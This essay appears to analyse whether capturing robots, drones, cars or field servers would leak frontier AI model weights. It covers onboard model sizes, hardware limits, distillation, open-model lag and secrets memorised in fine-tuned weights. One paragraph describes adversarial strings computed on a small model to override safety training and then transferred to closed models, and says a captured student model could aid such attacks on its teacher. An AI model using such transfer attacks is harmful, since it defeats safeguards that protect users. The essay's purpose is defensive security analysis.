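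A captured detector is almost no help in building a frontier model. Its 5 million weights contain nothing about grammar, law or programming. A thousand different detectors of this size would have 5 billion weights in total, less than half a percent of the number in Mistral Large 4, and there would be no way to combine them into a model that could answer a question. The exception is a machine that carries a general-purpose model.

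However, even the best frontier model can't replace a captured detector for testing countermeasures, because a detector built with the model's help won't necessarily make the same errors as the enemy's.

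## Machines that carry general-purpose models

Nobody can turn a captured detector into a frontier model, but some robots now carry models that follow instructions in ordinary language and handle unfamiliar objects. Capturing such a robot would amount to stealing a frontier model only if the weights were on the robot, nobody had published them, and the model was near the frontier.

How near the frontier a captured model must be to be worth having depends roughly on how far open-weight models lag. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capability index described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the best open-weight models trail such models by about four months, a captured model that trails them by five is no better, on average, than one the thief could download. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, though. *How far behind are open models* compares 17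 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. A captured model could therefore still be worth having when it is most of a year old, but probably not when it is two years old.

### Robots

Many of the newest robots run a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs movements as numbers. Google DeepMind announced three robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents one of them, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, as the version that runs on the robot itself. Another, ER 2, plans the work, talks to people and checks whether each step has succeeded. According to *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and developers reach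 it through an API. Someone who steals the robot therefore gets the model that moves its arms, but not ER 2, which has the broadest abilities and stays in a data centre.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) doesn't give the model's size, but says the developers built it on their on-device Gemma models, part of Google's family of small open-weight models. On-Device 2 itself is still closed, and only selected testers can use it. It outputs only movements and has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training. Someone with the weights could try to train it to write text again, but would probably end up with something like a small Gemma model, which they could have downloaded.

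A rival robot maker would have more use for On-Device 2. Parada reports that the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, its success rate on an unfamiliar robot rose from 24% to 76% with more practice data, while the previous version reached only 33%. Moving a recovered detector to another drone can take weeks, so On-Device 2 would be unusually easy to reuse. Stealing it would be like stealing a driving model, which is also expensive to replace and of little use for writing software or breaking into networks.

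The American company Figure runs its whole system on board its robots. The original version, described in Figure's *Helix*, has two parts. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters turns that interpretation into movements 200 times a second. The newer version, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, that keeps the robot balanced. In a demonstration, a robot running this version unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help.

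Almost 99% of the original Helix's parameters started out as an open-weight model that Figure had downloaded. Figure then trained that model and the remaining parameters together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control. A thief would get the results of that training, which could be valuable to another robot company, but would not get a frontier language model.

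Nvidia publishes its robot models. It released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use (NVIDIA, 2026). The successor, GR00T 2, has a smaller Turbo version that runs inside a humanoid robot. In November, Nvidia promised to publish the weights of both GR00T 2 and Turbo in December, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). On that schedule, anyone who took the weights from a robot in late November would have had them a few weeks before their release. Some buyers won't need to download anything, because a humanoid due in early 2027 will come with the GR00T platform already set up, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026).

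| Model | Weights on the robot | Unpublished | Near the general frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | No | Yes | Closer than the others |
| Helix | Yes | Only Figure's changes | No |
| GR00T N1.7 | Yes | No | No |

### Cars and field computers

In-car assistants often fail the first condition. Since 2024, Volkswagen's voice assistant has passed questions it can't answer to ChatGPT over the internet, so a car thief gets at most a connection that the provider can cut off. Cerence, which supplies voice assistants to car makers, has developed a language model that runs in the car, but adapted it from Phi-3, an open-weight family from Microsoft. Driving models are also becoming more general. GamesBeat's *Nvidia expands open model families for agentic, physical and healthcare AI* lists Alpamayo 1.5, which reasons about the road and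 accepts different camera arrangements. Like Phi-3, it belongs to an open family, so it fails the second condition.

Armies have a stronger reason to run a language model locally, because an enemy can jam their links. In 2025, EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes offline assistants for soldiers, built one by further training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on about 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. If an enemy captured a laptop with this assistant, the model's general abilities would be no loss, because OpenAI had already released gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download.

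Closed models also run outside their developers' ordinary data centres. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on computers isolated from the internet. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on servers that customers keep on their own premises and can run without any outside connection. GPT-4 was still close to the frontier in May 2024, so that installation met all three conditions. However, it was in a guarded facility, where an enemy army was unlikely to capture it.

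### What fits on a machine

The storage formula helps estimate which models a machine could carry. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 7 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 billion bytes, or 3.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4, takes up 500 gigabytes when stored the same way.

Running a model takes somewhat more memory than storing it. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model, plus about 9 gigabytes for the text being processed and the supporting software. The table applies these figures to four computers. Storyboard18's *Nvidia lays out full-stack push to become the Android of general-purpose robotics* (2026) gives the Jetson T4000's memory, and IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) gives the larger T5000's. The portable server is a hypothetical configuration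 of eight 96-gigabyte workstation cards in a transport case.

| Computer | Memory | Share taken by 3.5 GB | Share taken by 500 GB | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 11% | 1,560% | 40 billion parameters |
| Jetson T4000 robot module | 64 GB | 5% | 780% | 100 billion |
| Jetson T5000 robot module | 128 GB | 3% | 390% | 220 billion |
| Portable server (assumed) | 768 GB | 0.5% | 65% | 1.4 trillion |

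The small model fits easily on every computer in the table. Even the $249 Jetson kit, from the same family as the modules in the Russian drones, has 8 gigabytes of memory, which is enough if the conversation is short. The trillion-parameter model fits only on the server. A robot would need at least five T5000 modules to hold it, and the modules would have to exchange data at every step.

A robot's need to react quickly further limits the size of its model. To produce one token, a conventional language model has to read all its weights from memory. The T5000 reads about 273 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 78 tokens a second with the 3.5-gigabyte model, but fewer than three with a 200-billion-parameter model that fills most of its memory, which is too slow for a robot that is about to drop a glass. GR00T 2 Turbo makes a prediction every 124 milliseconds on this type of module,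 or about eight a second, similar to the larger part of Helix. Infobae reports that when Nvidia added a separate language model to plan how to sort rubbish, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

Power is also scarce. The humanoid that IT-Online describes has a battery of just under one kilowatt-hour, which lasts about three hours, and its T5000 draws up to 130 watts. At 600 watts each, the server's eight cards would empty the same battery in 12 minutes. For the next few years, a machine that carries a frontier model is therefore much more likely to be a truck, ship or container with a generator than a robot or small drone.

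### What a distilled model reveals

A developer can use distillation to fit some of a large model's skills into a small machine. Engineers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, describe how a thief can do the same with a list of questions. In both cases, training looks for the student that minimises

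the sum, over all questions x, of the difference between student(x) and teacher(x)

Training pushes the student to match the teacher only on the questions on the list. The student may also answer similar questions well, but it may not match the teacher on subjects the list leaves out. The owner trains the student with access to the teacher's weights, so someone who captures a well-made student probably gets a better imitation than they could have made by querying the teacher through an ordinary account.

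Someone who captures the small student model still can't reconstruct the large teacher model it was trained from. The student's 3.5 gigabytes contain 28 billion bits, while the teacher's 500 gigabytes contain 4 trillion, so an enormous number of different large models could have led to the same small one. Training a new large model on the student's answers wouldn't help much either, because those answers leave out whatever the student didn't learn from the teacher.

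For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on answers from R1, its model with 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI lists their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. The list doesn't include R1's own scores, so the comparison here is with OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model at the time.

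| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, without R1's answers | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 62% | 74% |
| Qwen 14B trained on R1's answers | 48% | 74% |
| o1 | 75% | 84% |

Distillation closed about half the gap on GPQA Diamond between the 32-billion-parameter model and o1. The two students did equally well on the broader test, but the smaller one scored 14 points lower on the hard science questions. How much ability carries over to a student depends on its size and the task, and an average score can hide the loss.

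Part of the gain may not have come from R1's knowledge. University researchers trained a Qwen model of the same size on only 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and it scored 64% on GPQA Diamond. It is hard to teach much science in 1,000 examples, so they more likely taught the student to work step by step with knowledge it already had. If so, a captured student would reveal even less about its teacher than its scores suggest.

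A student model may be more useful than an unrelated model for attacking the teacher. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed strings of text that made Vicuna, a small open-weight model, ignore its safety training, and tried them on closed models. The strings worked much more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude 2, where they succeeded about 2% of the time. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Claude 2 might also have been better defended, so the evidence is far from conclusive. The owner of a fleet of robots should still assume that an attack which fools the onboard student has a better than usual chance of fooling the teacher in the data centre.

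### Devices catch up, and so do free models

The onboard models will keep improving. Epoch AI's table lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and a score of 31% on GPQA Diamond. By May 2025, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%. That model would fit on the cheapest Jetson, whereas GPT-4, at its estimated size, would take up 900 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

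Epoch AI has estimated how far models that can run on a single gaming card lag behind the frontier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index (which combines several tests), a little over 7 months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months on LM Arena (where people vote for the answer they prefer). On LM Arena, the small models were gaining 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

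The real lag is probably longer. The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The calculation also assumes fairly short conversations. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens needs more than twice as much memory for the text in progress, which leaves less room for weights. A gaming card is also an imperfect stand-in for a robot's computer, which has more memory but is slower.

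Even a lag of six months would not make robots much more attractive to thieves, because Epoch AI measured open-weight models. Whatever a gaming card can run at that delay is free to everyone. A captured closed model is useful only as long as it beats the best free model that fits on the same hardware:

thief's lead = lag of the best free model that fits − lag of the captured model − time since installation

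Suppose free models of that size are nine months behind the frontier, and the captured model was four months behind when the maker installed it three months ago. The captured model is now seven months behind, which gives the thief a two-month lead over free models. That lead disappears if the robot has gone five months or more without an update. Machines usually stay in service for years, so unless makers update them often, most of the models a thief could capture will be out of date.

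This argument depends on companies continuing to publish good small models. If they stopped, or if governments restricted publication, free models would fall further behind and every closed model in a robot would become more valuable. The argument also relies on average performance, and a closed model might be far better than any free one at a particular task, such as repairing machinery.

### A restricted model near the front

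The clearest exception is a restricted model on a server that an enemy could capture. Suppose an army keeps its best cyber model at a headquarters near the front because the satellite link is unreliable. The model is near the frontier, and its unpublished weights are on the server. If the enemy takes the server and can read it, the capture amounts to the theft of a frontier model, which the enemy can then run without the developer's monitoring and filters.

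Some of the best protections in a data centre don't help when a machine at a headquarters is captured. A limit on outgoing data, for example, doesn't slow down someone who can take out the drive and copy it. Protecting the model then depends on encryption, as it does with a drone. Headquarters staff can destroy the key before they leave, which may not be possible on a crashed drone, but they have to remember to do it while under attack.

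There would be far fewer of these servers than drones, so the enemy would have fewer chances to capture one. If an army had 20 of them, and each had a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of being captured in readable condition, the chance of losing at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. But while a readable copy of a drone's detector might give the enemy weeks of better camouflage, a single captured server could give a hostile state a general-purpose model that it could copy onto hundreds of servers.

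The army would also have to consider what it gains by placing the restricted model at the headquarters. If an open-weight model does the job almost as well, the army can use that instead and would lose little from its capture. If the restricted model is much better, capturing it would help the enemy by roughly the same margin. The army could keep the restricted model in a guarded data centre and give the headquarters an open-weight model to use when its link to the data centre fails.

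### Secrets in fine-tuned weights

A small, outdated model can still be a serious loss if its owner has trained it on secret data. When an army fine-tunes an open-weight model on intelligence reports, some of the reports' contents may end up in the weights. An enemy who captures the fine-tuned model can compare its answers with those of the public original to see which subjects the army added.

Language models can repeat their training text word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these (34%) were copies of training text, some with people's names and phone numbers. Because they checked only passages that looked memorised, the 34% is not the share of the training text that GPT-2 had memorised. The study also doesn't show how much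 of a given collection an enemy could recover.

The value of a secret in a captured model doesn't depend on how capable the best models are. A model that helps with hacking loses its advantage when a free one catches up, but an informant's name may remain dangerous for decades, and the enemy will still know it after the fleet's models are retrained. For this kind of loss, a captured laptop with a 7-billion-parameter model could matter more than a server with the best model in the world.

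Robots may raise a similar problem for companies. GR00T 2 predicts a few seconds of video along with the movements, so a version that a manufacturer had tuned in its own plant might be able to generate rough pictures of the production line. This is speculation, and a competitor would probably learn more from a former employee. The skill a robot has learned may also be easy to reproduce. In Nvidia's tests, GR00T 2 averaged a 95% success rate on 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each, although Infobae notes that Nvidia chose tasks the model was already known to do well on.

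Owners can avoid much of the risk by keeping secret documents out of the model's weights and storing them in a separate encrypted database, where the model can look up what it needs for each question. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 reportedly worked in a similar way, reading the agencies' files without learning from them. If a unit has to abandon its computer, it can destroy the key to the database. The enemy then gets only the model and the few pages it was reading at that moment, which may still be in its working memory.
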